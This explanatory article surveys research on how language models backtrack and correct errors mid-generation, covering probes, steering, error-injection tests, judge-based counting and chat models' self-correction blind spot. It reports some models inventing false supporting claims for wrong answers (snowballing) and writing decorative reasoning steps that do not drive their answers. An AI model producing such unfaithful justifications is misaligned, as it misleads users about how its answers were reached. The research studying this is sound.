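# How language models backtrack and correct errors while generating an answer

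## What mid-generation backtracking is and what might explain it

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting one small piece at a time. Sometimes it backtracks, which means it questions, withdraws or redoes something it has already written in the same generation, with no new message from the user in between. For example, it might write a sum, then "Wait, that's not right", and then a different sum. Backtracking includes the many cases where nothing was wrong with the original text. Self-correction is the narrower case in which the model replaces an error with a correct statement. Words that often begin a revision, such as "Wait", "Actually" and "Hmm", are called correction markers.

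How often a model backtracks depends on what kind of model it is. Developers tune a chat model to follow instructions, but don't train it to reason at length. They further train a reasoning model to write out a long stretch of reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. This training uses reinforcement learning, which can reward traces that end in right answers, or has the model imitate another model's traces. Chat models backtrack occasionally, while reasoning models do it routinely. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three open models and found a word such as "Wait" or "But" immediately after at least half of the intermediate answers.

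### How a model writes an answer

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far, called the context, it computes a probability for every possible next token, $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, and a selection rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Other settings sample at random according to the probabilities, so they sometimes pick an unlikely token. The chosen token joins the context and the model runs again. This process, called autoregressive generation, never removes a token. If the model writes 50 where it should have written 30, the 50 stays in the context and can influence every later prediction. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model has to deal with sampling errors mainly by generating more tokens.

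In one test problem, John takes his dog to a groomer who charges $100 and gives new customers 30% off, so the grooming costs $70. A separate model planted a mistake in the first 100 or so tokens of a solution by changing the discount to 50%. The model under test then had to continue the text as if it had written all of it. The answer can go three ways from that point.

- The error carries on. Half of $100 is $50, and the answer comes out as $50.
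- The next line takes 30% of $100 and arrives at $70, with no mention of the 50% above it. This is silent recovery.
- The text states that the discount is 30% and not 50%, redoes the calculation and arrives at $70.

Qwen 2.5 72B, a chat model, corrected the error explicitly, but only after finishing the wrong calculation and writing down a final cost of $50. It then pointed out the discrepancy and started over. In another problem, the experimenters changed the number of servings in a carton of ice cream from 15 to 20. The smaller Nemo 12B still divided the 60 servings needed by 15, which gave the right answer but left the false 20 uncorrected in the text.

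Silent recovery may be the most common of these outcomes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) studied injected errors, which are mistakes that experimenters place in a model's partial answer, and sorted the continuations into the same kinds. It reports silent recovery in 45.3% of them, explicit correction in 26.9% and a wrong final answer in 27.8%. On those figures, looking only for written corrections would miss more than 60% of the recoveries.

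### Why a later token can expose an earlier mistake

It is odd for a model to correct itself. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why, if a model can produce the right answer, it did not do so the first time.

The order of computation is part of the answer. Most of today's language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to let each token position draw on information from earlier positions but never from later ones. While the model is computing which number goes before "% discount", it has only probabilities over possible numbers and no finished claim to check. A few tokens later, the context contains both the finished claim and the 30% in the question, and attention can draw on both. The model can then compare the two numbers, which is a different task from producing one and often an easier one.

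*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from decision neuroscience between first-order and second-order systems. In a first-order system, a single signal both selects the answer and sets the confidence in it. Under greedy decoding, the selected answer is by definition the one with the strongest signal, so a first-order system has no signal that could indicate an error. A second-order system adds a partly separate evaluation of the finished answer, and this evaluation can disagree with the choice. The paper compares this to a person who cannot recall a fact but still recognises that a suggested answer is wrong.

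Their evidence comes mainly from trivia questions put to the chat model Gemma 3 27B. They examined the model's internal activity at the line break just after the answer, the first position from which the whole answer is visible. That activity predicted whether the model would later judge its answer wrong, and did so better than the token probabilities or the model's stated confidence. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second, a small gain that can't be due to a lucky second draw because decoding was greedy throughout. When asked to verify its wrong answers, the model still endorsed 68% of them. Because they prompted the model to check its answers, the experiment shows that an evaluation can exist right after an answer, but not whether a model will act on it unprompted.

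### Asking for a check in a new turn

Much of the earlier literature on self-correction studied that prompted case. Huang and colleagues used a typical procedure in which the model answers, is prompted to review its answer and write feedback, and is then prompted to answer again. Without outside feedback, this lowered accuracy. GPT-4's score on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. It rose, to 97.5%, only when the experimenters used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, which requires already knowing the answer. On the same kind of problem, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work in which prompted feedback from the model itself had succeeded on general tasks. Reliable external feedback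 did help, as did large-scale fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

That verdict is now dated. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models and found gains on most tasks. The largest gains were on SAT, a logic problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek V3.1's score rose from 78.6% to 92.7%, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. But on a multiple-choice reasoning test, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 13.25% of the problems, and its score fell slightly.

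When checking is hard, prompted review remains unreliable even in much stronger models. In *SciΠvot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, choose between an AI agent's research plan and a senior researcher's correction of it. When the models first reviewed their choices without feedback, they fixed 422 wrong choices and introduced 302 new ones. In a second review, they fixed 264 and introduced 305.

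None of this establishes what happens within a single generation. A review prompt tells the model when to check and presents the answer as something to assess. It may also push the model to change an answer that was fine. There is no such prompt during generation, so any revision has to start from the model's own computation on the text so far. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask why a model that can correct a mistake when asked later does not correct it immediately.

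### Tools for looking inside a model

Researchers read and alter the numbers inside a network to learn what happens there before the model writes "Wait". A transformer maintains a long vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it, so the vector accumulates what the model has computed at that position.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether an answer is wrong, from that vector $h$. It computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot h + b$, using weights fitted on labelled examples. Its success is usually measured by the AUROC, which *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines as the probability that the probe gives a randomly drawn right answer a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. Kumaran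 and colleagues' probe predicted which of Gemma's wrong answers the model would go on to flag with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of outward signals.

A probe may score highly because it detects that a question is hard, rather than that an answer is wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that, after accounting for question difficulty, internal activity early in the reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions, though it still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question. A successful probe also shows only that information is present in the model, which may not use it.

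Steering tests whether a model uses information represented in its activity. The experimenter takes two groups of examples, subtracts the average activity in one from the average in the other, and adds the resulting vector $v$ to the residual stream during generation: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign. Cheng and colleagues built such a vector from moments when a reasoning model reported high or low confidence in an answer it had just proposed. In Olmo 3 32B, adding the vector lowered the probability of a backtracking word as the next token by 0.22, and subtracting it raised that probability by 0.36. This is causal evidence, although strong steering can put a network into states it would not reach by itself.

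Ablation removes a component or signal to see what depends on it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic and found that it occasionally stopped and restarted on the right subject. They identified 26 internal features that seemed to be involved. Setting these to zero made answers with more than one attempt 25% less frequent, so the features contribute to the behaviour, but most of it remains without them.

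### Three explanations and what they predict

One explanation is that the model detects its own errors internally. After the false 50%, some part of the network registers the mismatch with the question, and that signal raises the probability of a word like "However". If so, the model's activity should differ between wrong and right claims before any marker appears, weakening the signal should make corrections rarer, and reversals should cluster after mistakes. The probing and steering results above fit this explanation, but *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (2026) is evidence against it. It examined 15,200 reasoning traces from four fairly small chat models and found that they failed mainly at monitoring errors as they occurred. Even when the error was pointed out, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. But the study relied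 on confidence that the models stated as percentages, and a model can carry information internally that its stated confidence leaves out.

Another explanation is that backtracking is a learned habit of style. Reasoning traces follow a pattern in which an answer appears, then "Wait", then a check, then the answer again, and a model may write "Wait" because it has reached the usual place for it. If so, models would write "Wait" about as often after a correct answer as after a wrong one, most reversals would lead back to the same answer, and suppressing them would barely reduce accuracy. In support of this explanation, Cheng and colleagues found that about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, even though the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace. *Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 study of reasoning models, reports that removing the internal signal behind these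 reversals roughly halved their number and left accuracy unchanged. More broadly, *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) finds that over 30% of the reasoning steps Kimi-K2.6 wrote on a mathematics benchmark had almost no causal effect on the final answer.

These results are strong evidence that much backtracking is unnecessary, but weaker evidence that it does no real checking. A real check that confirms a right answer also leaves the answer unchanged, and the half of the reversals that remained after the intervention could include the useful ones.

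The remaining explanation is that models learn to backtrack from training text that contains revisions. Ye and colleagues observe that people who spot a mistake in an article delete it, so ordinary text seldom shows an error followed by its correction. A model trained on such text has few corrections to imitate. If this explanation is right, models trained without this kind of data will carry errors forward even when their internal activity marks them as errors, and adding retry data, in which a correction directly follows a wrong step, will help them correct those errors.

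As expected, the training sets differ. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted correction markers in collections used to train chat models and found a median of zero per example, compared with 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning traces. But Tsui also found that appending the word "Wait" after an error led chat models to correct many mistakes they otherwise left uncorrected, with no extra training. The models must already have had some of the ability, and revision data may mostly teach them when to use it. The "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in R1-Zero also complicates the training-data explanation, because DeepSeek trained that model by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, without first giving it example reasoning traces to copy.

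These explanations can all be true of the same model. Revision data would explain where the behaviour comes from, while error detection and style would explain what triggers it, and the same training text could teach a model to write "Wait" both after errors and at certain points in a trace. There are signs of such a mixture. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a steering vector, taken from a model before its reasoning training, that induces backtracking in the reasoning version but not in the original. In the one model that *Backtracking is Decorative* maps in full, a component that evaluates whether the reasoning is on track also existed before reinforcement learning, which added the gate linking that component to the written reversal. A model could therefore have a real error signal and a trained habit of writing "Wait" in response to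 it, but apply the habit so broadly that it also writes "Wait" after correct answers. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that changes one thing at a time, for instance replacing 50% with 30% in the same sentence and comparing how often a reversal follows.

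## How revisions are identified and counted

Suppose a model writes "So the answer is 70. Wait, let me double-check. 30% of 100 is 30, so yes, 70." A search for "Wait" would count this as a revision, but a rule that requires a change of plan or a corrected mistake would not. Researchers search for keywords, mark the points where the model proposes an answer, ask a language model to judge the text, or inject an error and see what follows. A published rate of backtracking is hard to interpret without knowing which of these methods produced it.

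### Keyword matching

The simplest method is to search for correction markers. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Daniel Theron searched for "wait", "mistake", "error", "incorrect", "revisit", "correction", "let me re" and the stems of "re-examine" and "recalculate". Theron checked 100 random matches and found that 94% were real reconsiderations. The rest were phrases like "let me rewrite the equation". These false matches were about equally common in every experimental condition, so they can't explain the large differences between conditions. But checking matches only measures precision, the share of matches that are real revisions, and not recall, the share of real revisions that the search finds. The list doesn't include "Actually" or "Hmm", so the search would miss a correction like "Actually, the discount is 30%".

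Silent recoveries contain no marker. When Theron had Qwen2.5 7B continue from its own first mistake, 21.4% of the continuations reached the right answer, but only 1.4% contained a keyword. More than nine in ten recoveries must therefore have been silent or used words outside the keyword list.

Keyword counts can also include words the model didn't write. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Renee Jia and Di Mu first classified continuations after injected errors with a simple rule that treated "wait" or "actually" as a sign of self-correction. The rule classified 59% of cases. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, it mistakenly counted correction words from the experimenters' injected text as the model's. On grade-school mathematics, it missed continuations that simply calculated the right answer. Replacing the rule with a judge model raised the measured rate of silent recovery on the mathematics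 problems from 41% to 94.5%.

Bad labels distort any research that uses them. A probe trained on the rule's labels reached 99.9% accuracy because the labels closely tracked which kind of error the experimenters had injected. With the judge's labels and the same internal activity, accuracy was 75.0%.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses keywords to compare both the number of backtracks and their average length, which it calculates from keyword occurrences and the total length of the reasoning. A keyword may show where a revision starts but not where it ends, so the calculated length measures how closely the keywords are spaced.

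### A language model as judge

A judge model can read the text around a marker and decide whether the reasoning changed. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) applied this method to more than a million traces. Most came from Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model that they were training by reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. They cut each trace to 4,096 characters and searched it for a long list of cues. If the search found one, GPT-4o judged whether the trace contained a shift in reasoning, which required both an explicit cue and a material revision, such as a rejected hypothesis or a new method. Traces with no cue, or with an invalid or uncertain verdict, counted as having no shift. By these rules, 6.31% of traces contained a shift.

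The method is designed to avoid counting false revisions, even if it misses some real ones. Cutting long traces short removes any revisions that come late in them. The judge's prompt also described these events as rare, which may have lowered the count. The search for cues probably missed few revisions, since a human check of 100 cue-free responses to mathematics problems found no shifts.

A bigger limitation is that a shift in strategy is not the same as self-correction. The human annotators who checked the judge had instructions to count only switches of method and to exclude small arithmetic fixes. By that standard, a model that replaces a false 50% discount with 30% and redoes the sum has corrected itself but has not shifted strategy.

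People also found the distinction hard to apply. Six volunteers labelled 20 traces, and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa between pairs of volunteers was 0.42. GPT-4o scored 0.79 against the majority vote, but 20 traces are too few to establish much. The paper is inconsistent about DeepSeek-R1, whose shift rate on one mathematics benchmark is at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in the detailed results.

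Other judge prompts define backtracking differently. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) has the judge count the times a model realises that a path won't work and explicitly goes back to try a different approach. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) uses almost the same definition but gives "Wait" by itself as an example, which may lead the judge to count the word alone. The prompt in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) also includes noticing a missed detail and pausing to re-read the problem. A model that writes "Hold on, let me re-read the problem" then carries on as before could score one backtrack under this prompt and none under the strictest reading of the others.

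### Answer proposals

Another approach is to select points in the trace first and then check each one for a revision. Cheng and colleagues use answer proposals, which are sentences that arrive at a candidate answer and after which the model could plausibly stop. "Therefore, I think the answer is 12" counts, but "Maybe the answer is 12" doesn't. For mathematics problems, a judge model lists every answer that the trace proposes, and software tags each sentence that contains one. The judge then selects the tagged sentences that are real proposals. The researchers then check whether the word after each proposal is "Wait", "But", "However", "Hmm", "Alternatively", "Maybe" or "Another".

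They compared the judge with their own labels on 60 traces. In mathematics, 91% of the sentences it selected were real proposals, and it found 79% of the real ones. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 87% and 91%. They had used the same labels to refine the prompts, so the judge may do somewhat worse on new traces.

A backtracking word followed 52% to 62% of mid-trace proposals, depending on the model, but only 1% to 2% of final ones. The definition of "final" creates part of this gap, because a proposal is final only if the model makes no other proposal after it. With final proposals included, the overall rates would be roughly 45% to 55%. The mid-trace rate was higher on harder problems, rising from about 40% on grade-school problems to 67% to 78% on competition problems.

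This method misses revisions in the middle of a calculation and those that open with different words, such as "Let me double-check". It also counts some text that reverses nothing, since "But" can introduce a minor remark and "Another way to see this" can introduce a confirmation. Most traces contain only one distinct answer, so the rate mainly measures how often models reconsider a question, not how often they correct a mistake.

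### Injected errors

When experimenters inject an error, they know where the mistake is and what the right value was. Jia and Mu started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step (for example, changing "She buys 3 more apples" to "She buys 7 more apples"), deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They then sorted the continuations into three categories: error propagation (a wrong final answer), self-correction and silent recovery.

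This sorting depends on reading the final answer correctly. Human annotators examined 35 continuations that the scoring rule had marked as propagation on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model had reached the right answer in 14 of them. Such mistakes usually happened because the software had picked up a stray letter "A".

Models can also respond in ways that fit none of the labels. When the experimenters inserted a confident wrong answer into Llama 3.1 8B's solutions to grade-school problems, the model wrote nothing more in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated the insertion as the final answer. The experimenters classed these cases as propagation but left them out of their main results.

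### How the judge prompt changes the count

Whether a continuation is labelled silent recovery or self-correction depends heavily on the wording of the judge prompt. Jia and Mu used four wordings to relabel the 15,336 continuations in which Gemma 2 9B had not propagated the error. The share labelled silent recovery ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The share of propagated errors could not change, because Jia and Mu did not relabel the continuations that propagated the error.

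In a typical borderline case, an injected step contains the false claim that "not(True)" equals True, and the model then calculates with the correct value, False, without mentioning the claim. Under the production prompt, which was used for the paper's main results, the judge had to count this as self-correction because the model had corrected the value "through computation". Nemo 12B's answer would also count, because the model divided by the right number of servings even though the wrong number was still in the text.

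Two human annotators then labelled 500 continuations without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with each other on 97.4% of the labels, and on all 500 continuations about whether the error had propagated. Their consensus on propagation matched the paper's labels 96.2% of the time. This is better evidence for the propagation label than its stability across prompts.

On the full set of labels, agreement was only 76.0%, and most of the disagreement was in one direction. The annotators read 86 of the 119 continuations labelled self-correction as silent recovery, and made the opposite change in only 13 cases. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so 86 out of 119 does not estimate the rate in the whole dataset. However, agreement was almost the same, 76.7%, in a small random part of the sample.

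The prompt wording that best matched the annotators' labels classified 89.2% of the recoveries as silent. It matched those labels 84% of the time, compared with 63% for the production prompt. If its classifications are right, explicit self-correction made up about 8% of all Gemma's continuations, rather than the 26.9% in the main results.

### Injected errors and a model's own errors

An injected error is off-policy, meaning the model didn't write it, while a mistake the model makes itself is on-policy. Off-policy errors may be easier to notice for several reasons. Jia and Mu accept that no model would spontaneously write some of their injected steps, such as a sudden assertion that the answer is clearly the Golgi apparatus. The injected step also conflicts with the correct work before it. And because they used only questions the model had answered correctly, the model can probably produce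 the right step again. When a model makes its own mistake, the misunderstanding behind it may also have shaped earlier steps and could affect any later check.

Theron measured how often four models recovered from errors in their own solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each solution with a reference solution to find the first wrong step. In a separate test, it identified that step exactly in 85 of 100 flawed solutions. Theron removed everything after the wrong step and sampled new continuations. With no added hint, the models reached the right answer in 3.0% to 21.4% of continuations, and keywords appeared in 0.5% to 7.7%.

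Llama 3.1 8B, which was in both studies, recovered from its own errors in 13.4% of continuations, compared with about 87% after numerical errors were injected into grade-school problems. Some of this gap comes from the choice of problems, since Theron picked ones that the model sometimes failed, while Jia and Mu picked ones that it had just solved.

The size of an injected error seems to matter little. In Jia and Mu's tests, changing a number by one led to about as much propagation as more than doubling it. But even a small change conflicts with the surrounding text, so this doesn't show that injected errors are as hard to notice as natural ones. Injected errors also aren't always easier to recover from, as Llama's tendency to stop at a confident wrong answer shows.

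### Which measurements can be compared

*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* divides traces into chunks and finds backtracking in 3% to 10% of the chunks. This range is not directly comparable to d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's 6.31%, which is a share of whole traces. If each chunk had an independent 5% chance of backtracking, about 87% of traces with 40 chunks would contain at least one backtrack. The real share would be lower, because the chunk-level study also found that backtracking chunks tend to cluster.

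*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) measures how revisions cluster in 6,000 traces from Qwen3 8B on competition mathematics. It separates isolated repairs from bursts of moderate to severe revision, which a simple total would count together.

| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| d'Aliberti and Ribeiro | A cue and a judged change of reasoning | Traces | 6.31% |
| *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* | Revision of an earlier step | Chunks of traces | 3–10% |
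| Cheng and colleagues | "Wait", "But" or a similar next word | Mid-trace answer proposals | 52–62% |
| Jia and Mu | Self-correction under the production prompt | Continuations from injected errors | 26.9% |
| Theron | A keyword anywhere | Continuations from the model's own errors | 0.5–7.7% |

The studies also used different models and token limits. Most of d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's traces came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and their mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens. Cheng and colleagues used 32-billion-parameter reasoning models and allowed up to 32,768 tokens, which leaves far more room to backtrack. But the definition of a revision affects the count even on the same text. In one of d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's tests, cue words alone flagged 1.2% of a single model's mathematics traces, while the judge flagged 0.3%.

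The safest comparisons are between conditions in the same experiment, provided the detector makes similar mistakes in each. Rates of recovery from injected errors are also reasonably comparable across studies that use similar errors and problems, because recovery is judged by the final answer, but they don't measure how well a model recovers from its own errors. The split between silent recovery and self-correction is comparable only between studies that use the same judge prompt, preferably one whose labels match those of human readers. Rates per trace, per chunk and per proposal can't be converted into one another without data on how many units each trace has and how the revisions cluster.

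Jia and Mu found that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, propagated fewer injected errors than Gemma, and the judge labelled more of its continuations as self-correction. They measured propagation from final answers, but the self-correction result depends on the production prompt, and the human annotators read only Gemma's continuations. The reasoning model may therefore not have openly corrected itself more often than Gemma.

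## Self-correction in chat models without reasoning training

Chat models can notice and fix a mistake partway through an answer, but more often they build on it. They correct the same mistake far more often when it appears in a user's message, so many of these failures can't be due to missing knowledge. It is less clear how far this holds for mistakes a model makes itself.

### Snowballing hallucinations

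Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of the problem in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They put 1,500 yes/no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, asking whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given university, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. These questions take several steps to work out, but both models wrote "Yes" or "No" as their first token more than 95% of the time and then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

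After a chat model gives a wrong answer, the answer stays in the context, and the model can add false claims that fit it but that it would reject on their own. Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing. When shown the false claims they had made to support wrong answers, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Telling the models to think step by step made wrong answers much rarer, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. GPT-4 occasionally admitted a mistake and revised its answer. Zhang and colleagues suggested making this more common by fine-tuning models on wrong solutions followed by an apology and the correct solution.

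Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured snowballing in long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the largest. The pattern also held among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, so differences in topic difficulty don't fully explain it.

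The ratio rises partly because larger models make fewer errors to begin with. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the largest. Those figures put the rate after an unsupported claim at about 80% in the smallest model and about 50% in the largest. The largest model still did better after an error, but the error increased its rate of unsupported claims by a larger proportion.

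### Errors inserted into a model's own solution

Silver and colleagues, whose test included the dog-grooming problem described earlier, measured how often seven models recovered from an inserted error. In one condition, each model wrote a 100-token opening, Llama 3.1 405B altered it, and the original model continued from the altered version. In another condition, all seven models continued the same altered openings, which Llama 3.1 405B had written.

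The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). QwQ and R1 are reasoning models, and the other five are chat models.

| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, own opening | GSM8K, shared opening | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, own opening | MATH-500, shared opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
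| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Larger chat models recovered more often. When the opening of their own answer contained an error, the three smallest models lost an average of 78 percentage points on GSM8K, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B each lost 53. But the models come from different families, so differences in training could explain part of this pattern. The scores depend only on the final answer, so they include recoveries in which the model never acknowledged the error.

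GSM8K is a public dataset, so a model might recover by recalling a familiar answer. Silver and colleagues tested this with 100 GSM8K problems and a version of each with changed details. Llama 3.3 70B recovered on 40% of the originals and 41% of the changed versions, and Qwen 2.5 72B recovered on 39% and 46%. Familiarity with the problems therefore doesn't seem to explain the recoveries.

All five chat models kept a larger share of their normal accuracy on the harder problems. Llama kept 45% of it on GSM8K and 70% on MATH-500. This may be because 100 tokens are a smaller part of a long solution, which leaves the models more text in which to catch the error.

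QwQ's score depended heavily on how the opening was written. On GSM8K it scored 66.4% after its own altered openings but 24.0% after the shared ones, well below Llama's 46.4%. The completions suggest that QwQ often failed to start its usual self-questioning when the opening was in another model's style. Silver and colleagues infer that QwQ's reinforcement learning may have tied its error correction to a particular writing style. R1 scored almost the same with either kind of opening, so reasoning training doesn't always create this dependence.

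### The same error from the user and from the model

A model that doesn't correct an error in its answer may be unable to recognise the error at all, or may fail to recognise it only while continuing its own answer. Tsui's Self-Correction Bench distinguishes these possibilities by placing the same error either in the model's own unfinished answer or in a user message, to which the model writes a new reply. For example, when the answer that 1 + 1 is 3 was inserted into one model's own turn, the model ended the turn without comment, but it corrected the same answer when it came from the user.

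The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 grade-school problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with real errors from model-written solutions. Tsui scores each model by its blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in model's own answer})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error comes from the user and 20% when the same error is in its own answer. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 75%. A model that scores 8% and 2% has the same blind spot, so the blind spot doesn't measure how capable a model is. On the harder problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 89%, but it corrected only 18% of the errors that came from the user.

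Across 14 open chat models, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The average was 62.8% in a smaller test on logical deduction and on tracking objects as they change places. Qwen3 14B, with its reasoning mode off, solved 99.6% of the object-tracking problems when the error came from the user and 9.6% when the error was in its own answer.

Two closed models had smaller blind spots, averaging 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the user's errors but only 42.7% of the same errors in its own answers. The test requires users to supply the beginning of a model's reply, which most closed models don't allow, so it's hard to say whether the newest closed models have the same weakness.

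Tsui's results also show that size alone doesn't produce self-correction, since scores rose with size in two model families but not in a third. On errors in their own answers to grade-school problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.9% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 27.5%, while Qwen 2.5 scored 19.0% at 7 billion parameters and 58.0% at 72 billion. But Qwen3, again without its reasoning mode, scored 9.2% at 14 billion, 5.0% at 32 billion and 7.3% at 235 billion.

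### What "Wait" and steering change

In Tsui's tests, adding "Wait" after an error in the model's own answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped. The table gives the average percentage of right answers across the chat models.

| Condition | Trivial questions | Grade-school problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in model's own answer | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
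| Same, followed by "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
| Same, followed by "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Error in user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

"Wait" also brought some chat models close to related reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3's average rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, compared with 90.8% for R1.

Some of the gain may come from making the model keep writing. An inserted sentence such as "The answer is 3" looks like a complete reply, and a model that stops there cannot correct it. Adding any word keeps the model from stopping there, but all three words in the table also signal a change of direction. Comparing them with a neutral word would help separate the two effects.

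Tsui also looked for an internal difference between how models process errors in user messages and errors in their own answers. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, he recorded the residual stream at the last token of each error. He then subtracted the average for errors in user messages from the average for errors in the model's own answers, and called the resulting vector the conversational-role direction. Subtracting this vector while the model processed an error in its own answer moved its activations towards those it would have for an error in a user message.

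On grade-school problems, this steering raised Llama's score from 1.9% to 25.8% at a moderate strength and 31.4% at a higher one. A random vector of the same size gave 1.9% and 2.8%, and steering in the opposite direction reduced the score to almost zero. Qwen's score rose from 19.0% to 31.4% and then 60.8%. Both models still scored well below what they did when the error was in the user's message (65.2% for Llama and 89.5% for Qwen).

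The vector came from grade-school problems but also helped on the harder ones, raising Llama's score from 2.0% to 13.4% and Qwen's from 14.1% to 20.5% at moderate strength, so it represents something more general than the content of particular errors. But on the trivial questions, it helped Qwen no more than a random vector did, and the higher strength lowered Llama's score from 48.6% to 27.3%. At that strength, before correcting the error, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn, as if it were replying to its own text.

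"Wait" seems to work differently, since it led to many more corrections while barely moving either model's activity along the conversational-role direction. These models must have at least two triggers for self-correction, and the experiment identifies only one in their internal activity. The other may come from training, since Tsui also found that fine-tuning on traces with corrections shrank the blind spot.

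### Whose claim it is, and whose turn

Moving an error into the user's message attributes the error to someone else and also makes the model start a new reply instead of continuing an old one. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effects of these two changes.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) kept the new turn in every condition. They inserted a false claim into a model's reasoning and told the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

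Relabelling the claim raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. The increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. On mathematics problems, GPT-4o's rate rose from 40% to 90% when the claim came from the user, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 53% to 93%. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only about 7 points, so drawing attention to the claim doesn't explain most of the effect. Each combination used at most 30 problems, chosen because the model had failed to flag the error without an audit instruction, so the rates don't show how common the failure is in ordinary use.

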